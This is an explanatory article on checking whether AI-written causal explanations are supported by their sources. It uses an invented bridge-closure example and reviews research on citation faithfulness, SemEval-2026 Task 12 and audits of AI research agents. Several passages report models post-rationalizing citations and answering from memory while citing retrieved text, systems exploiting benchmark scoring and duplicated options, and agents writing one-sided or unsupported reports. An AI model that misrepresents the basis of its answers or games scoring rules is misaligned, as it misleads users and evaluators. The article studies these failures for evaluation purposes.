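# Checking whether an AI's causal explanation is supported by its source documents

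## What does it mean for a causal explanation to be faithful to its sources?

A text is faithful to its sources if it claims no more than they support, whether or not the sources are right. Researchers use this idea to evaluate AI-written summaries and answers with citations. A causal explanation describes events and also claims, with words like "because", "so" or "which led to", that some of them caused others. It needs particular care because the sources can support every event without supporting the causal link between them.

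A why-claim is a statement that one thing happened because of another. Longer why-claims are usually chains, such as a budget cut that led to rust, which led to a crack. Each step is a causal link, and an evaluator judges it separately from the two events it connects.

Systems that answer from documents often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search step fetches passages that look relevant to the question, and a language model reads them and writes an answer with citations to them. In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment (*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, 2026), the search step ranked passages of roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) and gave the model the top five. The prompt instructed the model to use only those passages, to end each sentence with exactly one numbered citation, and to reply "I don't know" when the passages were insufficient.

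Some systems work in a different order. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that write the answer first and then look for supporting documents, and others that read documents, write an answer without citations, and then run a separate search for sources to attach. Whatever the order, nothing in the procedure forces the model to take a causal link from a passage. The model can take two events from two documents and supply the link itself.

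### A bridge closure

The following example is invented. A town's bridge has closed, and an AI system has five short documents about it.

| Document | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Inspection report, January | Two girders show corrosion. The bridge is safe. |
| D2 | Newspaper, 3 March | A lorry struck the bridge. |
| D3 | Council notice, 4 March | The council has closed the bridge because its staff found a crack in a girder. |
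| D4 | Letter from a trade union | The council cut the maintenance budget two years earlier. |
| D5 | Engineer's interim report, April | The cause of the crack is undetermined. Corrosion and impact are both possible. |

Someone asks why the bridge closed. The system answers: "The council cut its maintenance budget [D4], so corrosion spread [D1] and cracked a girder, which closed the bridge [D3]."

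The explanation reads well, and a reader who checks its citations will find a budget cut in D4, corrosion in D1 and a closure in D3. Whether it is a good explanation depends on what it is for.

### Truth, support and the model's own reasoning

An explanation can be true without being faithful to its sources. Suppose the engineer's final report appears in the summer and finds that corrosion caused the crack, and that the bridge corroded because the council could no longer afford to repaint it. The answer would be correct, but it would still have gone beyond its documents in April, when nobody had established any of this. If instead the council had some other reason for closing the bridge and didn't disclose it, the claim that the bridge was closed because of the crack would be false but faithful to D3. Wallat and colleagues similarly note that an answer can be wrong because it correctly cites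 a document containing false information. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on making generated text more faithful, distinguishes factuality, which is agreement with the real world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with the input. Text can be factual but unfaithful if it adds true information that the input lacks.

Researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean that an explanation describes how the model arrived at its answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal influence on the statement. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital can write "Berlin" from memory and then attach a passage that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. The citation is correct, and it looks the same as one from a model that used the passage to answer.

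There is decent evidence that models post-rationalize citations. Wallat and colleagues took words from a model's answer, planted them in a passage the model had not cited, and ran the model again to see whether the citation moved. They estimated that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller model and scored every answer, whereas Wallat and colleagues had counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. When the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for about 3% on a set built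 from other web pages. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internals of one small model and found that its citation decisions rely heavily on shallow cues, such as the same person or thing appearing in both the answer and the source.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed a value, such as a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original value must have been answering from memory. Depending on the model, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify, though for one model the figure ranged from 4.6% to 16.3% depending on how far they moved the date. Automatic support checkers did no better than chance at identifying these claims. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer, so a check for agreement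 passes. But part of the failure they measured was due to bad checking. For one model, none of the 35 passages cited for answers from memory contained the value the model had given, because the researchers had edited it out, so a checker that compared the dates properly should have caught all 35.

These experiments mostly concern names and dates, and none of them traced where a "because" came from. They do show why an evaluator should separate how the model reached its answer from whether the sources support it. In the bridge case, the model may have drawn its explanation from stories about neglected bridges in its training data and cited D4 without relying on it. Nobody can tell from the answer whether this happened. Source faithfulness concerns only whether D1 to D5 support the answer, which a person can determine from the documents and the answer without access to the model.

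### Why "the cause" can have several correct answers

A question such as "why did the bridge close?" may have more than one right answer, and an evaluator needs some idea of what would count as one before grading any links. A direct cause is the event that triggered the outcome. A background condition is a longer-standing circumstance that made the outcome possible or more likely without triggering it. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on finding direct causes in news reports, gives the example of a flood in which prolonged heavy rain is the direct cause and global warming is background.

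Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this distinction reflects anything in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example of a struck match. People name the striking as a cause of the flame but not the oxygen, although the match would not have lit without it. On the traditional view, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, the choice depends on what we happen to find noteworthy. Scientists from a planet without oxygen in its atmosphere might well name the oxygen, and they would not be wrong. But H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote on causation in the law, held that the choice is far from arbitrary, because people tend to pick out what is abnormal and treat the normal as background. Expectations about conduct also matter. If a plant dies because neither of two neighbours watered it, and only one had promised to, we name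 only that neighbour's failure as a cause.

Both sides allow that one event can have several causes, so it hardly matters which side is right when checking an AI's answer. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* gives the example of four movers carrying a piano upstairs. Each mover's effort is a real cause of the piano's arrival, and the staircase is a background condition. On this account, "the cause" refers to whichever cause is most salient in the context, much as "the dog" refers to the most salient dog. Explanations can also differ in their level of description. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) explains a broken vase first by the cat that knocked it off the shelf and then by cracks spreading through a brittle material, and neither explanation is wrong.

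In the bridge example, someone who asks why it closed in March when it was open in February wants to hear about the crack, and perhaps the lorry if the lorry caused it. Someone who asks why this bridge closed while a newer one stayed open may want to hear about corrosion. A union official who sees the budget cut as the abnormal event will cite that. An evaluator therefore should not mark an answer down merely for choosing a different cause from the one the evaluator had in mind.

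This tolerance covers only the choice among causes that the documents support. If the documents support another cause for the same outcome, that cause is a rival explanation, and the answer should mention it so that readers don't take the chosen cause for the only one. Rival coverage is the share of source-supported rival explanations that an answer mentions. A rival need not exclude the answer's own explanation. For example, corrosion may have weakened the girder, and the lorry may then have caused it to fail.

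### Grades of support

Support comes in degrees, and the strongest form is entailment. A text entails a claim when anyone who accepts the text must accept the claim. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, build a set of definitions on it for judging summaries one sentence at a time. Let D be the source document, E outside knowledge of the world, and s the sentence, and write D ⊨ s for "D entails s". Their main classes are then:

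- Explicitly supported: D ⊨ s, and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D.
- Implicitly supported: D ⊨ s, but some part of s has no such equivalent.
- Contradicting: D ⊨ ¬s, meaning that D entails the opposite of s.
- Out-dependent: D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do.
- Fabricated: D does not contradict s, and neither D alone nor D with E entails it.

The definition of explicit support includes the word "relation", and "because" expresses a relation. The document must therefore contain the cause, the effect, and something equivalent to the connection between them, though not necessarily the word "because". In one of the documents Ding and colleagues use, a public backlash over pollution "prompted" a local government to relocate a factory, which is clearly a causal link.

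The out-dependent class exists because annotators disagree about how much common knowledge a summary may rely on. One document reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won six green jackets, and a summary turns these into six victories at the Masters Tournament. A reader who knows golf will call that supported, but one who doesn't won't find it in the text. About 9% of the sentences fell into this class, averaged over the models examined. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people annotate faithfulness, instructs a model acting as evaluator to apply a stricter rule. A sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and unsupported inferences make it unfaithful.

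Causal links across several documents need a slightly different scale, because a single article seldom leaves its causal story as open as five documents by five authors do. A yes-or-no scale would not distinguish a link that somebody has proposed from one that nobody has, so this scale has five grades.

| Grade | What the documents contain | In the bridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | One document gives the link itself, in whatever wording | Crack to closure (D3) |
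| Entailed together | No single document gives the link, but anyone who accepts several of them must accept it | None |
| Suggested | A document offers the link as possible or likely, or contains evidence for it that falls short of establishing it | Corrosion to crack (D5) |
| Absent | The documents contain the events and nothing that connects them | Budget cut to corrosion |
| Contradicted | A document denies the link or contains something that rules it out | None |

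Two of the grades do not appear in the example, but different documents could produce them. Suppose the engineer's final report blamed the crack on an impact in March, and a police log showed that the lorry was the only thing to hit the bridge that month. Together the two documents would entail that the lorry caused the crack, although neither would connect them on its own. If the engineer had written in April that corrosion played no part, that would contradict the link from corrosion to the crack.

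If an answer asserted a link as fact when the sources merely suggested it or didn't contain it at all, Ding and colleagues would call the link fabricated, unless outside knowledge filled the gap. Separating the two cases is useful because they need different corrections. A suggested link becomes faithful once the writer adds "possibly", but an absent link has to be removed or labelled as a guess. Sources can also disagree with each other, a complication that Ding and colleagues' data avoid because they removed documents that contradicted themselves. If a newspaper states a link and a council contradicts it, the evaluator has to record both grades.

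### Scoring the answer

The documents support all four events in the system's answer: the budget cut, the corrosion, the crack and the closure. A strict marker might deduct something for saying the corrosion "spread", because it was recorded at only one inspection, which cannot show that. An evaluator who checked only the events would give the answer four out of four.

It also contains three causal links. The link from the crack to the closure passes because, in D3, the council gives the crack as its reason for the closure.

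The answer states that corrosion caused the crack, but the documents only suggest it. The engineer in D5 considers corrosion a possible cause. D5 doesn't contradict the answer, because "undetermined" describes what the engineer knew in April, and corrosion may still prove to be the cause. The answer also cites D1 for the corrosion but omits that the same inspection found the bridge safe. That finding doesn't rule out the link, since a girder can be sound in January and crack in March, but a reader would want to know it.

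No document links the budget cut to the corrosion. The cut appears in the union's letter and the corrosion in the inspection report. Most readers would probably accept the link anyway, because they know that neglected steel rusts. In their survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) distinguish general causal relations (smoking raises the risk of lung cancer) from particular ones (smoking caused this patient's cancer). Neglect promotes rust in general, but it does not follow that this cut caused this rust. The corrosion may be older than the cut, or the council may have saved the money by spending less on road markings. The link therefore fails even the looser standard that allows outside knowledge, because the documents and the general relation together still do not entail it.

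So one of the three links has the support that the answer's wording requires. The answer also leaves out the lorry. D2 reports that the lorry struck the bridge, and D5 lists impact as a possible cause of the crack, so the lorry is a rival explanation. Because it is the only rival, rival coverage is zero out of one.

The same answer thus scores full marks on its events and one third on its links. Under the strict rule in *Averaging Bias* it would score zero, since it is a single sentence and contains an unsupported inference. The score depends mostly on the unit being checked, and a checker that splits answers into short single statements can easily produce the highest one. Summarization researchers met this problem some years ago. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) lists a "discourse link error", in which a summary joins statements in the wrong order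 in time or with the wrong connective. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) describes the same fault in summaries that copy whole sentences from the source, where a stray "but" or "also" can lead readers to infer a relation that does not exist. Readers can be misled even without a connective. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, produced misleading causal stories just by reordering true statements.

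A faithful answer from the same five documents might be: "The council closed the bridge because its staff found a crack in a girder [D3]. The engineer has not determined the cause and considers corrosion and impact both possible [D5]. An inspection in January had found corrosion [D1], and a newspaper reported on 3 March that a lorry had struck the bridge [D2]." This answer asserts only the causal link in D3 and presents corrosion and impact as possible causes of the crack. It leaves out the budget cut. Adding the cut as a last sentence, with its citation and without any "so", would keep every sentence accurate, but many readers would still take it for a cause.

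## Can models find the direct cause across many news reports?

An AI system that answers questions about the news may have to find the cause of an event in twenty long articles, some of which are about something else. SemEval, a yearly series of competitions on language tasks, set this problem in 2026 as Task 12, "Abductive Event Reasoning". Abductive reasoning means inferring the best explanation for an outcome. In Task 12, a system receives an event, a collection of news reports and four candidate causes, and has to choose every candidate that is a direct cause. The best system scored 0.95 out of 1. Much of the score depends on how the organisers wrote the questions and awarded the points, so a high score does not necessarily mean the problem is nearly solved.

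### From CRAB to Task 12

Task 12 builds on CRAB, a benchmark that Romanou and colleagues published in 2023. CRAB contains about 2,700 pairs of events from the news, each with a score for how strongly one event caused the other. In *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts*, Koupaee, Bai and colleagues (2025) counted pairs with scores above 50 as causal and asked models to find all the causal links in an article. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on causal and non-causal pairs, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o scored 71% when asked directly and 79% when run in four roles that compared answers. Each role concentrated on one aspect of causation, such as the order of events or whether the second event would have happened without the first. Zhao and colleagues report that models do well on passages of a few sentences and much worse on CRAB.

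Cao and colleagues, who organised Task 12, adapted CRAB's procedure to whole collections of documents. They wrote 2,831 questions on 60 news topics from June 2016 to November 2025. Each topic has an average of 19.7 documents totalling about 28,000 tokens, and the longest topic has more than 91,000. To add misleading documents, the organisers searched for keywords that were related to a topic but tended to bring up reports on other events, and mixed those reports in.

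### How the organisers built the questions

GPT-4.1 extracted events from the articles sentence by sentence, and people removed the malformed ones. GPT-4.5 then merged different descriptions of the same event and arranged the events in a timeline for each topic. People checked these timelines. The process produced 865 events.

Every earlier event on a timeline was a candidate cause of the later ones. Three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) gave each candidate pair a causality score from 0 to 100, and the organisers used the spread between the three scores to identify uncertain pairs. Three annotators then independently labelled each remaining pair as having no causal relation, a moderate one or a strong one. "Moderate" meant some direct connection with limited evidence. The organisers kept the majority label and discarded any pair that received three different labels.

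The wrong options are of three kinds: events that happened after the outcome, events that share names or keywords with it but did not cause it, and background factors. A question about the bridge might look like this, with "The council closed the bridge" as the event to explain:

| Option | Kind |
|---|---|
| Council staff found a crack in a girder. | Right answer |
| An engineer reported that the cause of the crack was undetermined. | Later event |
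| An inspector found the bridge safe in January. | Related event that is not a cause |
| The council cut the maintenance budget two years earlier. | Background factor |

One real question is about why videos of the assassination of Shinzo Abe, Japan's former prime minister, spread on social media. The right answer is that a man fired twice at Abe. The wrong options include the arrest of the suspected gunman and Abe taking up a government post in the early 2000s.

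### The scoring rule

More than one option can be right, and the score for a question depends on the whole set that a system chooses:

- 1 point if the set is exactly right.
- 0.5 points if every chosen option is right but at least one right option is missing.
- 0 points if the set contains any wrong option or is empty.

If the right options are A and C, choosing both scores 1, choosing only A scores 0.5, and choosing A, C and D scores 0. Omitting a true cause therefore loses at most half a point, but including a false one loses all credit.

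Suppose a system assigns one option a probability of 1, two others a probability of 0, and the last a probability of p. If it names both remaining options, its expected score is p. If it names only the certain one, it scores 0.5 when the other is right and 1 when the other is wrong, for an expected score of 0.5p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.5p. Naming both is better only when p is above 2/3. To maximize its expected score, the system should therefore leave out a cause it rates as 60% likely, though an evaluator interested in coverage of rival causes would want that cause included.

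In the training and development data, 56.42% of questions have one right option and 43.58% have several. A system that always named exactly one right option would score 0.5642 + 0.5 × 0.4358, or about 0.78, without ever fully answering a question with several causes. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the winning system, reports that only 18.3% of test questions have several right options. The same one-cause system would score about 0.91 on the test set, which would have tied for second place.

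### Results

Before the competition, the organisers tried three models on 200 questions. The models read either the full documents or timeline summaries that Gemini 2.0 had written from them.

| Model | Full documents | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.66 | 70.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 53.65 | 60.72 |
| GLM-4 | 58.12 | 60.36 |

All three models did better with the summaries, and Cao and colleagues conclude that long, noisy documents are a large part of the difficulty. That is plausible for Qwen, which gained seven points, but GPT-4's gain equals only three or four questions out of 200 and may be due to chance. The summaries may also have made the causal question easier, since whoever summarises a story has to decide which events mattered. These percentages are not closely comparable with the competition scores. The organisers must have scored the pilot differently or averaged several runs,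 because 200 scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 cannot average 68.66%.

The competition attracted 122 participants, and the final leaderboard lists 19 systems. These are some of them:

| Team | Score | Method |
|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.95 | Filters the documents, has a large model analyse each option, then makes the answers consistent |
| d-itlab | 0.91 | Judges each option separately in stricter and stricter stages, then combines the results in a trained classifier |
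| HCMUS_RepeatedGames | 0.90 | Selects evidence and fine-tunes (trains further) a model with 32 billion parameters |
| KDW | 0.88 | Extracts a graph of facts from the documents and trains a small model to imitate a large one |
| CausalMinds | 0.88 | Fine-tunes GPT-4.1-mini on the questions with the options in shuffled order |
| uir-cis | 0.80 | Fine-tunes a 32-billion-parameter model and takes a majority vote over nine answers |
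| sutta | 0.76 | Selects evidence and checks options with an 8-billion-parameter model, without training it |

The lowest score was 0.30, and choosing one option at random would score about 0.26. Some teams report lower ranks in their papers than the leaderboard shows, probably because the leaderboard leaves out teams that did not submit a paper. *d-itlab at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Terao and Tachioka, 2026) reports third place for the system listed second, and *KDW at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) reports eighth place for the one listed fourth.

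Many teams adapted to the scoring rule. Terao and Tachioka tuned their system for precision, aiming to avoid wrong options even if it missed some right ones. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *uir-cis at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, concluded that dropping doubtful choices worked better than trying to recover missed causes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule encourages systems to behave like cautious verifiers.

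They also conclude that finding the evidence is the main constraint on the task. Zou, Yang and Zeng (2026), in *sutta at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, built on the same assumption, and their system first isolates the relevant passages. The winning team's filter links documents with similar wording or meaning, follows the links from the documents closest to the question, and drops those it cannot reach, about 27% of the total. But this raised the scores of three strong models, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, by less than one point out of 100 each. An older and smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained nine points, though on only 100 questions. Irrelevant material in the documents seems to have been a problem mostly for weaker models, and the pilot had used models much weaker than those available to the competitors.

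### What a high score shows

The winning system's largest gain came from rules that don't use the documents. Karafyllis and colleagues noticed that 22.9% of the training and development questions contain the same option more than once because of how the organisers assembled them. Identical options must be both right or both wrong. The organisers had also written several questions about many of the events, so a judgement about an option in one question could correct the answer to another. On the test set, such rules raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.904 to 0.952 and GPT-5.2 from 0.912 to 0.949. Someone asking about a real event would not list the same candidate cause twice, and Karafyllis and colleagues say that the rules would need adapting for other benchmarks. The scores without the rules, about 0.91, are therefore a better measure of how well models find causes. A system that always named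 one true cause would also score about 0.91.

The option "None of the others are correct causes" may be an even simpler clue. SemEval's *task data* describes it as an option in every question, but Karafyllis and colleagues found it in only 324 of the 2,219 training and development questions. They also report that "none" is the answer to 324 questions. If both counts are right, the option was correct every time it appeared, and a system could have learned to choose it whenever it was offered.

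Then there is the question of how good the official answers are. Cao and colleagues report the agreement between their three annotators as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by luck. The formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed between annotators and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if the same labels were dealt out at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The correction is needed because annotators who label nearly everything "no causal relation" will agree most of the time without reading carefully. For Task 12, alpha was 0.51, so the annotators disagreed about half as much as chance would produce. If random labels would differ on 60% of comparisons, for example, theirs differed on about 29%. Krippendorff's own textbook recommends drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and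 0.8, and Task 12 falls below that range.

The low figure does not mean that half the answers are wrong, because the organisers discarded the worst disagreements. Some of the rest must have been between "moderate" and "strong", which matters less than disagreement over whether there was a causal relation at all. But some official answers are doubtful even by the task's own definition of a direct cause as a trigger. One question asks why Taliban fighters spread across the streets of Kabul. Twelve of the 14 models that Karafyllis and colleagues examined chose the flight of Afghanistan's president. The official answer is that US troops had begun withdrawing in early July, which looks much more like a background condition. Karafyllis and colleagues count this as a bias in the models towards the nearest cause, but the answer key could as easily be wrong.

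The organisers chose the background factors used as wrong options partly because GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had given them low causality scores. Later models from the same three companies then achieved the best results without fine-tuning. People checked the pairs, so the answer key doesn't depend only on the earlier models' scores, but the later models could still have benefited from judging causes in similar ways.

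Even with a perfect answer key, the task would cover only part of explaining an event. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, divides the work into generating possible explanations and selecting among them. The organisers of Task 12 have already generated the explanations, so a system only has to select. In the bridge case, a system that inferred that the budget cut led to rust and the rust led to the crack could still choose "Council staff found a crack in a girder" and score 1. The task would not reveal those two unsupported links, because it doesn't ask the system to write them down. A system also couldn't answer that corrosion and impact are both possible causes of the crack, since it can only choose an option or leave it out.

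A model can also choose the right answer without using the documents. Cao and colleagues define a correct hypothesis as one that explains the event when combined with background knowledge, which includes information already stored in the model. Most of the topics are famous, such as Brexit, the storming of the US Capitol and the release of ChatGPT, so a model may be relying on that stored information. Running the systems without the documents would show how much it helps, but neither the organisers nor the winning team report doing so.

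### When models see too many causes, and too few

An older line of research suggests that models find causal links too readily. In event causality identification, a model reads a passage and decides whether one event in it caused another. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (Zeng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier result for GPT-4 on Causal-TimeBank, a set of annotated news articles. GPT-4 found 97.4% of the causal links that annotators had marked (its recall), but only 6.1% of the links it reported were ones they had marked (its precision). According to *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026), 298 of the dataset's 7,656 event pairs are causal, so a program that called every pair causal would have a precision of about 4%, not much lower than GPT-4's.

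Researchers use the term "causal hallucination" when a model claims that one event caused another although the two are unrelated. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happens because people often mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" and "therefore" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated, so a model sees few examples of events described as unrelated.

Zeng and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that reasons step by step before answering, on pairs of events in the same sentence from a news dataset called EventStoryLine. It found 90.0% of the annotated causal links (recall), but only 22.7% of the links it reported were in the annotations (precision). Precision rose to 37.5% and recall fell to 75.5% when they split the question into parts, such as which event came first, whether the second needed the first, and whether the first was enough to cause the second. A smaller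 model trained on annotated examples had a precision of 76.8% and a recall of 66.3%.

Some of the extra links may be reasonable. Causal-TimeBank's annotations mainly cover causes that the text makes explicit, so a model that infers an implied one will lose precision. The wording of the question also matters. In Zeng and colleagues' examples of the problem, the question is whether one event "can" cause the other. A lorry can crack a girder, so "yes" would be a fair reply about the bridge even though nobody knows whether this lorry did. But wording probably doesn't explain everything. *SERE* (2026) still describes causal hallucination as a clear gap between general language models and models fine-tuned for the task, and *CausalityCheck* (2026), which tested 18 models, found that current models misidentify causal chains.

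On Task 12, strong models mostly erred by choosing too few causes. Karafyllis and colleagues counted 1,389 such cases across their 14 models, and 52 in which a model chose too many. GPT-5.2 gave exactly the right set for 91.0% of questions with one right answer and 52.6% of those with several. On the 42 questions that no model got exactly right, the models chose an average of 1.2 options, while an average of 2.4 were correct. They often picked one cause in a causal chain and left out the others, or preferred a dramatic event to a less dramatic one. Asked why Lebanon's prime minister resigned after the Beirut explosion, all 14 chose the explosion that killed 200 people and omitted the destruction of medical facilities, which the answer key also counts as a cause.

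Karafyllis and colleagues think these habits come from training, because models from seven different families share them. But the models were also all given the same prompt, which told them to avoid chains with several steps and to select more than one option "only if each cause has strong evidence and is individually sufficient". This rules out causes that are sufficient only in combination. If corrosion had weakened the girder and the lorry had then broken it, neither would have been sufficient alone, so a model following the instructions should have left both out. The experiment therefore can't show whether the habits come from training or from following the prompt.

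Zhou and colleagues found the opposite error in an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. It chose too many options because it favoured causes that fit its prior knowledge over those in the retrieved evidence. Whether a model names too many causes or too few seems to depend on the model and on how the question is asked. People who ask an AI system why a bridge closed do not normally list candidate causes or warn it against naming too many, so there is little reason to expect its explanation to show the caution seen in Task 12.

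## How often do AI systems give unsupported or one-sided explanations?

An AI system that answers a real question has to write its own explanation, unlike the systems in Task 12. Zhao and colleagues note that evaluations of causal ability often score only the final answer, which makes it hard to tell why a model failed.

Nobody seems to have counted how many causal links in AI-written reports lack support. The closest evidence comes from audits of research agents, AI systems that search for many sources and write a cited report from them. These audits count unsupported statements of every kind. Researchers have also given models data that cannot establish a cause and checked whether the models' answers include a causal claim anyway.

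### The DeepTRACE audit

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public AI search engines and research agents. Of the questions, 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The results date from August 2025, and the companies have since released newer models.

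The researchers split each answer into sentences, which they call statements, and a language model marked the ones that helped to answer the question. They then built two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation matrix, a cell contains 1 if the statement cites the source. In the factual support matrix, a cell contains 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's answer) filled in the factual support matrix from the full text of the sources, making about 80,000 judgements.

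Five of the eight measures come from the grids. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues illustrate all eight with an answer that has seven statements and five sources.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | An answer to a debate question that lacks statements for the question's position, or lacks statements against it | No (three for, two against) |
| Overconfident answer | A one-sided answer with the highest of five confidence ratings | No |
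| Relevant statements | Share of statements that help to answer the question | 6 of 7 |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites | 0 of 5 |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1 of 6 |
| Source necessity | Share of listed sources needed to support every supported statement | 3 of 5 |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement | 4 of 7 |
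| Citation thoroughness | Share of all supporting pairs of statement and source that the answer cites | 4 of 10 |

These are the results for five research agents and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search:

| System | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 63.1% |
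| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 63.1% |

The ordinary search modes of You.com and Perplexity had lower rates of unsupported statements, between 23% and 47%. Perplexity's search mode gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the debate questions.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The researchers had people repeat 100 of the model judge's support judgements, and the correlation between the two sets was only 0.62. About 15% of the web addresses returned an error, and the researchers left those sources out, so a statement that relied on one of them could be counted as unsupported.

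Perplexity's 97.5% is also hard to reconcile with its other results. Its reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate, so each report had three or four accurate citations on average. But only about seven statements per report counted as relevant, and if 97.5% of those had no support, there was roughly one supported relevant statement for every six reports. Nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the model had marked as irrelevant, although it had been told that sentences with citations are almost always relevant. GPT-5's research agent scored exactly 87.5% on three measures and 12.5% on a fourth, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The audit is decent evidence that unsupported statements were common in 2025, but weak evidence about how the systems rank.

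DeepTRACE groups claims about dates, definitions and causes together and gives no separate figure for causal claims. Its method also makes some causal sentences hard to score. A model judged whether each source gave full, partial or no support, and the researchers reduced these judgments to yes or no. Each of the five documents would give the one-sentence answer about the bridge partial support at most, so whether the whole explanation counted as supported would depend on how the researchers treated "partial".

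### Leading questions

An answer needs only one sentence on the other side to avoid counting as one-sided, but even the best research agent failed to include one for more than half of the debate questions. The wording of the questions partly explains this. For example, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" assumes its own conclusion, so a system that lists only reasons for it is doing what the user asked.

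Narayanan Venkit and colleagues show that the wording of a question can determine which side an AI system favours. When they asked GPT-5's research agent why we should ban bottled water, its report was mostly in favour of a ban, but when they asked why we should not, its report was mostly against. The second report included the causal claim that a ban at one university had increased plastic waste because students switched to other drinks. Someone who read only one report would learn little about the other side.

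*PseudoBench* (2026) tests whether research agents will write reports in support of pseudoscience. OpenAI's agent Codex did so for 93% of 200 items when the prompt encouraged supportive work, and for 51.5% when the prompt was neutral. Slanted wording therefore accounts for much of the problem, but a neutral prompt can still produce a polished report in favour of a false claim.

An answer can meet DeepTRACE's definition of balance and still leave out a rival explanation. For example, if someone asked why budget cuts had closed the bridge, a system could mention that an inspector had found the bridge safe in January. That would count as a statement on the other side, so the answer would be rated balanced even if it never mentioned the lorry.

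### Later audits of research agents

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as research agents on 130 queries. For every citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the facts in the claim. A model judge made the last two decisions.

For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the share of citations that passed the fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Links from some older systems were less reliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined ten earlier models and agents and found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited had probably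 never existed.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls (such as searches) two of the models could make. The share of citations that passed the fact check fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall from the lowest limit to the highest was 42 percentage points. Onweller and colleagues think that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. If so, causal explanations that draw on many documents would be especially prone to error. But the fall may also occur because agents that search more write more specific claims, which are harder to support. The samples may be small too. At several limits, the percentages for Claude Opus 4.6 could come from as few as 40 or 50 citations (61.2%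 is 30 out of 49, for example). In the main comparison, the share of queries for which each model produced a cited report takes values such as 83.3% and 96.7%, which are impossible with 130 queries per model but fit 30.

The fact check fails a citation if the judge is uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage must also support all the uncited sentences before it, even those it wasn't meant to cover. But a claim passes if it is merely consistent with the source. D1 is consistent with the budget cut having caused the corrosion, so a judge following this rule could pass the unsupported link in the bridge answer. Like DeepTRACE, the fact check doesn't score causal claims separately.

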